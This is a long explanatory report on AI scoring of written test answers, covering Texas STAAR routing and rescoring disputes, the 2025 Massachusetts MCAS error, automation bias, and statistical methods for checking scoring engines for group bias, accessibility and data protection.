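Texas has the engine score answers first, then sends those it scored with the least confidence to people. The 3.2 million essays in the state's spring 2024 STAAR reading exams give an idea of what each design costs.

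| Design | Human readings for 3.2 million essays | Errors it tends to catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters, no engine | 6.4 million | A slip by one rater | Habits that raters share |
| One rater, engine as second rater | 3.2 million, plus extra readings where the scores differ | Large slips by the rater or the engine | Faults they share, such as overrating long essays |
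| One rater, engine as check | 3.2 million, plus the marks that the engine flags | Careless or drifting raters | Wrong marks that the engine agrees with |
| Engine first, uncertain answers to people | 1.9 million in Texas, including a random sample | Borderline and unusual answers | Errors that the engine makes confidently |
| Engine first, 10% re-read at random | 0.3 million | A general change in the engine's accuracy | Most individual errors, and rare faults |

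The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the engine made by Cambium, describes how Texas decides which answers people read:

1. Fixed rules give a zero to answers that are blank, refuse the task, are mostly in Spanish, repeat the same text, or copy at least 80% of their words from the passage or question. An essay of eight words or fewer also gets a zero. No person reads these answers.
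2. About 10% of the remaining answers go to people at random.
3. Answers with many unfamiliar words, or with scores that look odd, go to expert raters.
4. Answers for which the engine's confidence is in the lowest tenth go to people.

Whenever a person scores an answer, that score replaces the engine's. People scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million written answers in spring 2024, and the engine alone scored the rest. The random sample made up 9.6% of all answers, unusual answers 2.3% and low-confidence answers 16.4%. Cambium trains the engine on answers from earlier trials, then retrains it on the first human scores from the live test. The low-confidence share is well above a tenth because both versions flag answers. The retrained engine then rescores everything, so the version used does not depend on when a student sat the test.

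A separate statistical model produces the confidence value. It was trained on answers that people had also scored, and it predicts whether the engine's score will match a person's. It works reasonably well. On short answers, the engine's score matched the human score 87% of the time in the random sample and 73% of the time among low-confidence answers. The low-confidence answers were also harder for people to score, with agreement between two raters falling from 85% to 79%.

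Sending uncertain answers to people doesn't catch errors the engine makes with high confidence. When low-confidence answers are removed from the random sample, the engine's scores match human scores on roughly 90% of the remaining short answers. The engine alone scored about 4.5 million short answers that no rule had set to zero, so a person might have given a different score to more than 400,000 of them. Many of these differences would be matters of judgement, since two human raters also disagree on 15% of short answers. But some would be plain mistakes, and only the random sample could have found them.

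The cut-off is also relative: it is the lowest tenth, so each version of the engine sends about the same number of answers to people regardless of how accurately it scores. A developer could instead set a minimum match rate and send people as many answers as necessary to reach it, but the cost would be hard to predict.

Essays given automatic zeros have even less protection. They made up 10% of essays in spring 2024, or about 320,000, and nearly 16% of third-grade essays. The size of the random sample suggests that Texas drew it only from the other essays. If so, nobody routinely checks whether the rules are right to give a zero, for instance when a pupil quotes heavily from the passage to support a point.

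### Automation bias

Showing reviewers the engine's score can lead to automation bias. A reviewer who sees that the engine gave an essay a 4 may look for reasons to agree, even when the essay deserves a different score. The bias can also make reviewers overlook problems the engine did not flag.

Some of the clearest evidence that reviewers defer to automated suggestions comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% and 20% correctly. Experience therefore reduced the bias but did not remove it. Warning reviewers may not be enough either. *Complacency and Bias in Human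 Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of research on people who work with automated systems, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias.

Essay raters may behave differently from radiologists. A developer can test this by giving its reviewers some essays with deliberately wrong engine scores and counting how many of those scores they correct.

Hiding the engine's score until the rater has scored the answer is a more reliable remedy, and Texas does this when it sends answers to people. It also makes the agreement statistics meaningful, because a rater who had seen the engine's score might match it without judging the essay independently. But raters may still guess why an essay has reached them. Texas sends answers with unfamiliar words to its expert raters, who gave a zero for ideas to between 97% and 100% of such essays, depending on the grade.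 The Texas Education Agency's report suggests that these answers may no longer need human scoring. But in third grade, about 3% of the 1,868 essays flagged this way earned points for ideas, so without a human reader around 50 pupils would have received a zero they did not deserve.

### Texas since December 2023

Texas began automated scoring in December 2023, after a redesign of the STAAR exams increased the number of written answers six- or sevenfold. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The state argues that scoring everything by hand would cost more and delay results.

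The labor savings are plausible. Under the state's rules, two people read every essay sent to human scoring, and a second person reads about a quarter of the short answers. On that basis, people did roughly 4.1 million readings in spring 2024. Scoring everything by hand would have taken 14.5 million, or 3.5 times as many, a little below the state's estimate of four to five times. Spanish-language exams are still scored entirely by people, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

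In the first round of automated scoring, the number of students who got zero on their essays rose sharply, and school districts suspected the scoring engine. State officials replied that many students taking the December exam had failed it before. In a presentation, the Texas Education Agency added that the test's redesign had also affected scores by changing the essay questions and their scoring guides. Districts arranged their own checks, and the San Antonio Report described local leaders preparing to review essays that had received a zero.

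Some evidence supports the state. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), from ESC Region 13, a public agency that supports Texas schools, cites a trial on essays from spring 2023, before automated scoring began. The engine's scores matched those of human raters at least as often as the raters matched each other. The spring 2024 figures are more direct evidence. In the random sample, people gave a zero for ideas to between 21% and 47% of essays, depending on the grade, and the engine did so for between 18% and 38%. The engine gave fewer zeros than people in every grade.

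That comparison does not show what happened in December 2023, because the students and questions were different. It also leaves out the essays that received a zero under the fixed rules. If the system gave unfair zeros, those rules are a more likely cause than the engine's scoring, and they are the part of the process that people do not check.

A group of districts took the dispute to court, arguing that AI scoring made the exam less valid, and lost on appeal in July 2025. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals accepted the state's expert evidence, including that of Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its testing programme. Ho attributed the zeros to a real decline in achievement. Chief Justice Scott Brister also rejected the argument that successful rescoring requests proved the engine wrong, reasoning that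 a second score can show whether a person and a machine agree, but not which of them is right.

**The rise in requests.** Districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore a written answer, and the number of requests has grown quickly. Menchaca reports the figures for reading exams:

| Spring exams | Rescoring requests | Scores raised | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | Not reported |
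| 2025 | 21,620 | About 6,200 by late July | About 29% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

The 2025 figure for raised scores comes from the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), which was published before the state had finished its reviews. The same article reports that Dallas alone asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, which exceeds the state total in the table. The two counts must cover different things, such as answers and whole exams, so the increase since 2024 may be smaller than it looks.

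Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to districts learning from one another that they could ask for rescoring. Dallas had shown that requests could raise scores. About 43% of its requests in 2024 and 35% of its 5,420 requests in 2025 did so. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 students got a higher score in 2025, and seven of them went from failing English to passing. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class.

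### What the rescoring figures can show

About one in five requests led to a higher score in 2026. This share does not measure how often scores are wrong, because districts choose which answers to send and have reason to pick those whose scores look too low. They probably sent their strongest cases first, which would explain why the success rate fell as requests increased. Between 2025 and 2026, districts made about 43,000 more requests and won about 7,000 more increases, or about one for every six additional requests.

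Ordinary disagreement explains much of the rest. In the spring 2024 random sample, the engine and the human raters gave the same 0-to-6 score for ideas on about 54% of essays. Their averages were nearly equal, so human rescoring would raise the scores of about half the other 46%. More than one in five randomly chosen essays would therefore gain, even if the engine had no fault beyond the normal variation in judging writing. The 21% success rate among requests that districts selected is not evidence that the engine is unusually bad. Disagreement is rarer on short answers, so chance alone would raise only about 6% of those scores.

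In third grade in 2025, by contrast, about 70% of the exams that districts submitted for rescoring came back with higher scores. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 did, and in nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least four points on a 10-point scale. The ordinary variability of judging writing, which an official cited in answering another district's complaint, cannot easily explain changes that large. In the spring 2024 sample, the engine and raters differed by two or more points for ideas on only 7% of third-grade essays.

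Of the more than 13,300 scores that the state raised in 2026, the engine had originally assigned 58% and people had assigned 42%. But the engine also scores more answers than people do. If it scored 72% of them, as in spring 2024, a human score was almost twice as likely to be raised as an engine score.

That comparison is also unfair, this time to the raters. More than half of the answers that people scored in 2024 had reached them because the engine was unsure, so they included many of the hardest cases. A proper comparison would need the number of requests about engine-scored answers and the number about human-scored ones. Without it, the same corrections support opposite conclusions:

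| Assumed share of requests about engine-scored answers | Success rate, engine-scored | Success rate, human-scored |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

Even with the missing number, the state could not calculate the error rates, because districts may choose the two kinds of answer differently. The state could estimate the rates by drawing a random sample of final scores from each group and having two experts rescore the answers without knowing the first score or where it came from.

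The small number of changed scores, which the state also emphasises, is weak evidence of accuracy too. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed for under 0.5% of written answers on the reading exams, out of more than 3.2 million test takers. Districts requested reviews of about 2% of the exams at most, so few scores changed mainly because few reviews were requested. The state also never lowers a score on review, so the figure excludes every answer that received too many points.

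### The Massachusetts error

The 2025 MCAS scoring error got past routine checks. In mid-July, an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores did not match their essays. District leaders reviewed three of the essays and found that two scores were off by one and two points. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and the assistant superintendent judged that it deserved a 6. The district told the state, which had sent out preliminary results so that schools could report problems.

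*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores. Massachusetts described this as an average of one or two students in each of the 145 affected districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten in each. Cognia, the testing contractor, investigated and had the affected essays rescored, and the state said the problem was over by early August. Reviewers also rechecked the scores of randomly selected batches of essays. The state blamed a "temporary technical issue" without explaining it, so other states that use automated scoring cannot check whether they have the same problem.

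If the faulty essays were spread evenly, the 10% human re-reading would have included about 140 of them among roughly 75,000 essays. But if a person and the engine differ on even a fifth of essays, there would also have been about 15,000 ordinary disagreements, and 140 more would hardly change the average level of agreement. Someone looking for unusually large gaps, such as a 0 against a 6, would have had a much better chance of noticing the fault. Developers should therefore examine the largest disagreements every day, as well as the overall level of agreement.

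The Lowell assistant superintendent suggested that re-reading 10% of essays may not be enough for high-stakes results. Re-reading more would help individual students, but a fault affecting one essay in 500 would still be hard to see in an average.

### What a fair rescoring process needs

Students first have to know that software scored their answers. The state says it announced the change in September 2023, though the Longview News-Journal described the introduction as quiet. In December 2023, the agency outlined student reports that include points, a scale score and a performance level, but not whether a person or the engine scored the essay. Families also need to see the essay and the scoring guide to tell whether a score looks wrong. The Lowell teacher found the error only because the essays were available to compare with their scores.

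The request also has to be affordable. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, a request goes through the school district, which pays $50 if the score does not improve. About 51,000 requests did not raise the score in 2026, so districts may owe around $2.5 million, or about $190 for each score that went up. The fee discourages pointless requests, but it also favours districts that have the money and staff to make them. Dallas, one of about 1,200 districts and charter systems, made a quarter of the state's requests in 2025. The principal of the Dallas high school, where most students come from low-income families, doubted that parents there would risk $50 themselves.

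Texas has partly solved this with automatic rescoring. Since December 2025, it has rescored essays whenever a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). No one has to ask or pay, and the extra reading goes to the students for whom a single point matters most. But the rule can miss larger errors, because a student who wrongly gets 0 instead of 6 may be several points short of the next level. Automatic rescoring may also explain part of the fall in the success rate in 2026, if it corrected some scores before districts could challenge them.

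The person who rescores the answer should not know the first score, who or what gave it, or that anyone has complained. Texas hides the engine's score during normal scoring, but its description of rescoring specifies only that people do it. Its rule against lowering scores protects students from losing points for requesting a rescore, but it also lets a district gain just from ordinary disagreement between scorers, by submitting many essays and keeping the scores that go up. Equally good students in a district that submits nothing don't get this benefit. Rescoring every essay near a boundary, as Texas now does, spreads the benefit more evenly, and averaging the old and new scores would reduce the effect of luck.

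When a rescoring request succeeds, the developer should also look for similar cases. Massachusetts did this when it rescored all the essays affected by the fault, not just the three from Lowell. Texas has done it for questions that ask for a word, number or short phrase, which are scored by fixed rules rather than by the engine. In 2026 content experts decided which unexpected answers deserved credit, such as "ferst" for "first". This raised the scores of about 27,200 students out of 1.6 million exams, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). That is twice as many as rescoring requests produced, and no family had to ask. The third-grade essays of 2025 were an obvious candidate for a similar review, because the 70% success rate of rescoring requests suggests that many essays nobody submitted for rescoring also deserved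 more points.

Corrected scores also have to arrive before anyone acts on the old ones. In Texas they can come weeks after the school year ends, when a school may already have assigned a student to a remedial class. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that a problem at the state agency kept Arlington's rescored results out of the district's 2025 A–F ratings, so those ratings used scores the state had already agreed to review.

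## Testing for bias between groups of test takers

Rescoring corrects one answer at a time. It is a poor way to detect a scoring engine that marks everyone with a particular first language slightly too low, because each low score looks like an ordinary disagreement between raters. Finding that kind of error requires comparing whole groups, and how to compare them depends on how the developer defines fairness.

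### Three meanings of fairness

People use "fairness" to mean at least three things. *Equal treatment* means that everyone gets the same instructions, time and scoring rules. *Absence of measurement bias* means that people of equal ability get the same score on average, whatever group they belong to. *Equal outcomes* means that every group gets the same average score or passes at the same rate.

The Joint Standards discuss four views of fairness, which Johnson lists as fair treatment during testing, lack of measurement bias, access to the construct, and validity of individual scores. Equal outcomes are not on the list. A test can satisfy one of the four and fail another. For example, a typed exam with a strict time limit treats everyone alike but poorly measures the writing of a student whose hands are too stiff to type quickly. Giving that student extra time makes the treatment unequal but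 the score more accurate.

Equal outcomes matter more in US employment law. Federal guidelines treat a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Pass rates of 60% and 45% would be suspect, because 45 is 75% of 60. But equal outcomes don't make a test fair, since a lottery would produce them too. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, consider requiring equal outcomes too strict for testing. If groups differ in writing ability, a scoring engine that forced their scores to match would be unfair to the better writers.

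A gap in scores may reflect an injustice even when the test is unbiased. Students who never had decent English lessons will do worse on an accurate English test. A state that withholds diplomas because of such scores has a problem that a different scoring engine would not solve.

A gap between two groups' averages does not prove bias. In an invented example, two groups of 400 people answer the same two questions, and the developer splits the test takers into lower and higher scorers on the whole test.

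| Share answering correctly | Question 1, group X | Question 1, group Y | Question 2, group X | Question 2, group Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scorers (100 in X, 300 in Y) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Higher scorers (300 in X, 100 in Y) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 70% | 40% |

On question 1, group X is 20 percentage points ahead of group Y, but people with similar total scores do equally well in both groups. The whole gap exists because X has more high scorers. On question 2, members of Y do worse than members of X with similar total scores, which is a sign of bias. This difference accounts for only 10 of the 30 percentage points between the groups.

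### Who is in the data and who rated it

Before running any statistics, the developer has to count each group's answers at each score level, in both the training data and the held-out test set. If a group has many essays but very few with top marks, the engine has little chance to learn what that group's best writing looks like. Johnson also wants developers to record circumstances that might affect the engine's performance, such as disability and access to educational resources. Without data on disability, for example, a developer cannot check later whether its engine is fair to disabled people.

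The amount of data matters as well as the proportions. Researchers compared human and AI scores on 21 test questions for English language learners, the US term for pupils who are still learning English. They found no AI bias on questions with about 30,000 or about 1,000 training answers from these learners, but possible problems on those with only about 200. A developer that samples in proportion to its population will often have too few answers from small groups, so it may need to collect extra ones.

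One possible shortcut is to have a language model write the missing essays. ETS (2026) examined this by giving GPT-4 and GPT-4o example essays and scoring guides, then asking for essays as students from a particular racial or ethnic group would write them. The model could write a stereotype of the group, and a scoring engine trained on those essays would learn it. The engine's fairness check therefore has to use essays by real students.

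An engine trained on a balanced sample can still be biased. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can happen when the features an engine measures relate to true ability differently in different groups. For example, a Spanish speaker may learn "commence" early because it resembles *comenzar*, while a Chinese speaker may learn it only after years of study. An engine that gives both speakers equal credit for such words would tend to overrate the Spanish speaker.

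The raters need the same scrutiny, because the engine learns from their ratings. Duolingo's standards require the company to document its experts' demographic make-up and any bias in their ratings. Demographic make-up alone is weak evidence of how raters score, but without it nobody can check whether, for instance, raters who know Indian English treat its usages differently from raters who do not.

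### Testing questions for bias

Question 2 in the table shows differential item functioning (DIF): it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure is a common way to measure this. The developer sorts people by total score, usually into many levels, not just two. At each level it compares the odds of a correct answer, meaning the number right divided by the number wrong, and then combines the levels into one ratio:

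α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

A and B are the numbers of people in group X who answered correctly and incorrectly, C and D are the same counts for group Y, and N is the total number of people at that level. For question 1, α is exactly 1. For question 2, the lower scorers contribute 40 × 210 / 400 = 21 to the top sum and 60 × 90 / 400 = 13.5 to the bottom. The higher scorers contribute 18 and 10.5. So α is 39 / 24, or about 1.6, which means the odds of a right answer are about 1.6 times as high for group X as for equally able members of group Y.

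Testing companies commonly convert α to a scale that ETS uses, D = −2.35 × ln(α), and sort items into three categories.

| Category | Size of D, in either direction | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or not statistically different from 0 | Use freely |
| B, moderate | Between A and C | Use if no equally good A item exists |
| C, large | At least 1.5, and statistically greater than 1 | Avoid unless the test needs it and reviewers can defend it |

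Question 2 has a D of about −1.1, which puts it in category B. Because the category does not show the cause, specialists have to read the question and decide whether the difficulty comes from something irrelevant, such as a passage about cricket, or from a real difference in what the groups have learned.

DIF analysis can miss bias that affects a whole test, because it compares test takers with similar total scores on that same test. If every question were equally biased against group Y, Y's total scores would fall too, and no single question would stand out.

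### Testing raters and engines for bias

Differential rater functioning (DRF) is the same idea applied to scoring. It occurs when a rater or scoring engine is harsher to one group than to another whose answers are equally good. For a human rater, the developer can compare the rater's scores with other raters' scores on the same answers, separately for each group. For example, a rater who is half a point harsh only on Arabic speakers shows DRF, while one who is equally harsh on everyone is severe but does not show DRF.

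For engines, the method that ETS researchers now use goes back to Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*. Johnson and McCaffrey set out a version based on this equation:

engine score = a + b × true score + group effect + error

An essay's true score is the average that all possible raters would give it. If the engine is fair in this sense, which statisticians call separation, every group effect is zero, so essays with the same true score get the same engine score on average, whichever group their writers belong to.

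No one can observe the true score, and using a single rater's score instead can make an unbiased engine look biased. Suppose that essays from one group have an average true score of 3, essays from another have an average of 4, and raters' reliability within each group is 0.7. Among the essays that a rater scored 3.5, many from the lower-scoring group had a generous rater, and their average true score is 3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.35. Many from the higher-scoring group had a harsh rater, and their average is 4 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.65. An engine that gave every essay its true score would therefore appear to favour the second group by 0.3 points. Having two people score some of the essays makes it possible to estimate the raters' error from their disagreements and correct the equation for it.

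Johnson and McCaffrey tried the method on three reading questions for American middle school students, with 16,000 to 18,500 answers each. Their engine was deliberately simple and used only pairs of adjacent characters. On the first two questions, the largest gap between any two racial or ethnic groups was about 0.05 points on a three-point scale. The third question asked for an argument and used a four-point scale. Compared with the average student, Asian students gained 0.11 points on it, while American Indian and Alaska Native students lost 0.12, Black students lost 0.08 and Hispanic students lost 0.06.

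The researchers then looked for the cause. Asian students repeated the question's own words, such as "two" and "persuasive", more often, and the engine gave higher scores for the letter pairs in those words. They also used more distinct letter pairs, an average of 127 compared with 82 for American Indian and Alaska Native students, which added another 0.07 points. It is not clear that either habit is part of arguing well.

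A developer can retrain such an engine with a penalty for group differences. On the third question, this removed much of the unfairness and reduced accuracy only slightly, with the PRMSE falling from 0.62 to 0.60. But 0.62 was already low, and the researchers suggest that it might be best not to use the engine on that question. Johnson also warns that correcting for one set of groups can make the engine less fair to another, so the developer has to repeat the whole check afterwards.

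### Comparing engine and human scores by group

The most common check, which is simpler, is to calculate the standardised mean difference (SMD) between engine and human scores separately for each group. Suppose 1,000 people take a test and the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.70.

| | People | Engine average minus human average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
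| Group B | 100 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Group A gains 27 points in total and group B loses 27, so the overall SMD is zero. If scores are whole numbers, the effect on group B is the same as taking one point from 27 of its 100 members. Williamson and colleagues proposed a limit of 0.10 in either direction for each group, tighter than their 0.15 for everyone together, and group B's SMD is almost four times the group limit. A developer that reported only the overall SMD would miss this. Johnson and McCaffrey note that this is the only one of the four fairness checks in the 2012 guidelines with a numerical limit. The other three compare groups on how closely the engine's scores follow human ones, on reliability, and on how well the scores predict an outside measure.

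Group B is small, so the developer also has to check how much of the gap could be due to chance. In the earlier example of 100 essays, the differences between engine and rater had a standard deviation of 0.53 points. With the same spread here, the 95% margin of error on group B's SMD is 1.96 × 0.53 / (0.70 × √100), or about 0.15. The true figure probably lies between −0.53 and −0.24, well outside the acceptable zone, so the engine fails. With 25 people in the group, the range would run from −0.68 to −0.09, which just reaches the acceptable zone.

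Small groups are a bigger problem when the check finds no bias. A group of 100 with a measured SMD of zero could have a true SMD of 0.15 in either direction, so the check has not shown that the engine is fair to them. Reducing this margin to 0.10 takes about 220 people, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 880. Chance also produces false alarms. If a developer tested an unbiased engine on 148 first languages, the number that Duolingo's test takers reported in 2024–25, with 220 people for each, about seven languages would exceed the limit. Such flags are a reason to collect more answers before changing the engine.

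The SMD can also mislead when it is precise. An imperfect engine tends to pull scores towards the overall average, which raises the scores of low-scoring groups and lowers those of high-scoring groups. Johnson and McCaffrey show that if an engine's scores share 80% of their variation with the true scores, a group whose average true score is half a point below the overall average will get engine scores about 0.1 points too high. With a standard deviation of 0.70, that is an SMD of 0.14, over the limit, even though the engine scores equally good essays the same regardless of group. This pull cannot plausibly explain group B's result, because its members would have to average 1.35 points above everyone else, nearly two standard deviations, to lose 0.27 points this way.

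The developer should therefore use the SMD first to flag possible problems, then use the equation with group effects to find out what caused the flag. Neither result automatically settles whether the scoring is biased. Johnson and McCaffrey decline to set a general threshold for their own method because the right one depends on the stakes, how much the question counts, and whether a person also scores the answer.

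### What Duolingo checks

To train and test the scorer for its Writing Sample, Duolingo selects rated essays from roughly equal numbers of men and women with seven first languages: Arabic, Mandarin, Telugu, English, Spanish, Gujarati and Bengali. Burstein and colleagues explain that these languages were the most common among test takers and cover a broad range of language families. The company then looks for DRF by characteristics such as gender and first language, both in the final scores and in each feature. Checking each feature is useful because the biases of two features can cancel out in the total score for one group but not for another.

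Naismith and colleagues describe DIF analysis of questions by background characteristics such as gender, nationality and age. The analysts test each characteristic alone and then with the others held constant, which helps when two characteristics overlap, as nationality and first language do. If a question shows a large effect that nobody can justify, the company revises or retires it. The company keeps questions with minor effects and those with a statistically significant effect that reviewers judge to be fair and relevant to English ability.

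This is more than many testing companies describe in public, but it leaves several gaps. The seven languages in the balanced sample no longer match the most common first languages of test takers. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the ten most common included French, Portuguese, Korean, Hindi, Urdu and Nepali, none of which is in the sample. Telugu, Gujarati and Bengali are in the sample but were not among the ten. Duolingo tracks changes in its test-taker population every week, so it has the information to update the sample.

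First language is also a crude proxy for dialect. People from India and Canada make up 43% of the test takers who call English their first language, so a check that treats English speakers as one group could miss a penalty on Indian English. Neither account includes disability among the characteristics it names. Neither gives a threshold for a large difference, or results such as how many questions the analysis flagged or how many the company retired, so a university cannot learn from them how much bias Duolingo found.

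### What studies of language models have found

**First language.** In 2026, researchers adapted Gemma 3, Google's open model, to score essays by training it on 480 examples from two essay questions. They tested it on 12,100 TOEFL essays by native speakers of 11 languages, answering eight questions that were not used in training. The model put 78% of the essays in the same level (low, medium or high) as ETS had, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70. Within every level, speakers of European languages got consistently higher scores than speakers of East Asian languages, and the make-up of the training essays did not explain the gap.

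That looks like bias, but the width of the levels could also produce a gap. If European-language speakers' "medium" essays were on average nearer the top of the medium range, a fair model would also score them higher. Finer human scores would be needed to tell how much of the gap is bias.

An older ETS engine favoured different groups. A 2012 study that Johnson and McCaffrey cite found that the engine gave Chinese test takers relatively higher scores than people did, and Arabic and Hindi speakers relatively lower ones. Because one engine can favour a language group that another disadvantages, a developer that changes engines cannot assume that earlier fairness results still hold.

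**English learners.** A 2025 comparison on younger pupils' essays found that Project Essay Grade, the modern descendant of the 1966 system, produced larger disparities for English language learners than prompted language models did, though the language models also showed some bias. But in the comparison of 21 questions, engines trained on enough learners' answers showed no bias. The studies used different engines, pupils and amounts of training data, and "English language learner" covers both new arrivals and pupils who are nearly fluent, so differing results are unsurprising.

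A model can still guess at a student's background when the student's name and personal details are left out. Researchers gave GPT-4o essays from a public collection of more than 25,000 and asked it to infer the writers' gender and first language. It was partly successful, especially with first language, and its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. The guess may not cause the errors, because essays that are easy to recognise as non-native probably contain more unusual phrasing, which could itself mislead the scoring.

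Johnson and McCaffrey's figures on race come from a simple trained engine, so they do not show how a language model would score the same students. A 2022 analysis of one automatically scored speaking question found no statistically significant bias by gender or race, but one question is too little evidence to conclude that a whole testing programme is unbiased.

Evidence on bias is weakest for dialect and disability, because registration forms rarely ask about dialect and any one disability may affect too few test takers for a reliable comparison. A developer can still test for dialect bias by rewriting an essay in another dialect, with the same ideas and organisation, and scoring both versions. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) studies the related question of how writing style affects grades in mathematics, programming and essays. This choice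 of subjects is useful because style should never affect a mathematics mark but sometimes should affect an essay mark. *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example procedure for measuring bias in scores for multilingual learners, which a developer could adapt to its own essays.

### When the raters are biased

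Nearly all these checks treat human scores as correct, so they can approve a biased engine and reject a fair one. Suppose raters take 0.3 points off essays in a particular dialect, for reasons unrelated to what the test measures. An engine that copies the raters has an SMD of 0 for that group and passes. An engine that ignores dialect scores the group 0.3 points higher than the raters do and fails, because its SMD is +0.43 with the same standard deviation of 0.70.

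Better statistics do not solve this, because any bias that raters share becomes part of the true score. Johnson and McCaffrey assume that human scores are fair and insist that developers check this before using the method. But comparing raters with each other finds only those who differ from the rest, so it misses the bias they share.

Some evidence does not depend on the raters' habits. The developer can give raters matched essays that differ only in dialect, without telling them the purpose, and see whether the scores differ. It can have specialists in the dialect score a sample and explain each deduction. It can also compare scores with later university grades, although lecturers may share the raters' prejudices.

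Testing for bias requires deciding what the test is meant to measure (the construct). Taking marks off for "she been working" is bias in a history exam that measures historical reasoning, but it may be legitimate in a test of formal written English, where the dispute is over whether the test should measure formal English. Statistics cannot decide what a test should measure, so the scoring guide has to specify which features of language count.

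Comparing engines with people is still worthwhile when the raters are biased, because human scores remain the best available evidence of quality for most answers. A large gap between engine and human scores for one group needs explaining, though the cause may be bias in the human scores. A small SMD shows only that the engine adds little to whatever bias the raters had, not that its scores are free of bias.

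### Accessibility and accommodations

Group comparisons can miss people who have an unusual difficulty or belong to a very small group. For them, fairness depends more on the design of the test and on accommodations, which are changes to how a person takes the test, such as extra time. An accommodation that works well with a human rater can fail when AI does the scoring.

**Accents.** A program that scores speech usually turns it into text first. LaFlair and colleagues (2023) warn in *Computational Psychometrics for Digital-First Assessments* that most speech recognition systems have no training on second-language speakers, so they can penalise people whose accents human listeners understand easily. If the software transcribes "I live in Manila" as "I leave in Manila", the scoring program may count a vocabulary mistake the speaker didn't make. To measure this effect, the developer can have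 people transcribe a sample of answers from each accent group, then score both the human and machine transcripts. Where the human transcript earns a higher score, speech recognition errors lowered the test taker's score.

**Stammering.** Scoring engines may also measure words per minute and the length of pauses between words. A fluent English speaker who stammers can do badly on both. Duolingo includes fluency among the abilities its speaking tasks measure, and its standard accommodation of 50% more time per question may not help, because extra time does not remove the pauses. Test takers can request other accommodations, but the company's published list does not mention scoring by a person. It would be better to have a trained rater score the answer, with instructions to ignore the stammer, or to leave the timing features out of that person's score.

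**Assistive tools.** Duolingo also allows alternative keyboards, hearing aids, and screen magnifiers and readers, and it promises a reply to each request within three days. These tools help with most written questions, but they help less when the task is to describe a photograph, because a blind test taker cannot see it and a spoken description would give away much of the answer. Blind test takers need a different task, with evidence that its scores mean the same thing. Dictation software can also distort essay scores, because the scoring engine may count the software's errors as the writer's. Until enough people have used an accommodation for a reliable comparison, it is safer to have a person score their answers.

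**Devices.** Taking a test at home saves people a journey. For some Duolingo test takers, the nearest centre approved for UK visas is more than 1,000 kilometres away. Naismith and colleagues concede that Central Africa is poorly served by both test centres and the internet. The test also requires a Windows or Mac computer with a camera, microphone and speakers, a recommended connection of at least 2 megabits per second, and a phone or tablet to film the computer and keyboard. Duolingo waives the fee for some people, including through organisations that help those affected by war and natural disasters, but the waivers don't cover a laptop or a quiet room. Equipment can also affect scores, and even screen resolution can put some test takers at a disadvantage. A developer should therefore compare results by type of device and connection, as it does by first language, and provide somewhere to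 take the test for people who have neither.

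## Protecting test takers' data and the record of scores

Checking a test for bias requires data on students' race, first language and disability, which are among the most sensitive facts a developer can hold about them. The developer also has the only full record of how each score was produced, and a student who disputes a score needs that record to be complete.

### What a developer holds, from registration to deletion

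An online test with AI scoring and proctoring can collect a copy of a passport, a face scan, video and sound from the whole session, the timing of every key press, the answers, the scores, and any flags that software or proctors raised. School tests usually need less camera data, but they come with more background information because the school already has it.

| Stage | Data involved | Main risk | Main control |
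|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Name, address, identity document, language, disability | The developer collects more than the test needs | A written reason for every field |
| Sitting | Face, voice, room, keystrokes, answers | Staff with no need to see a student's home can watch the video | Proctors can open only the sessions they review |
| Transfer | Files passing between school, state and contractor | One stolen login opens everything | A second proof of identity; files that expire after collection |
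| Scoring | Answers, engine scores, human scores | An outside model provider keeps copies | A code in place of the name; a model on the developer's own computers |
| Release | Final scores | A student gets the wrong score | Comparison of each released score with its record |
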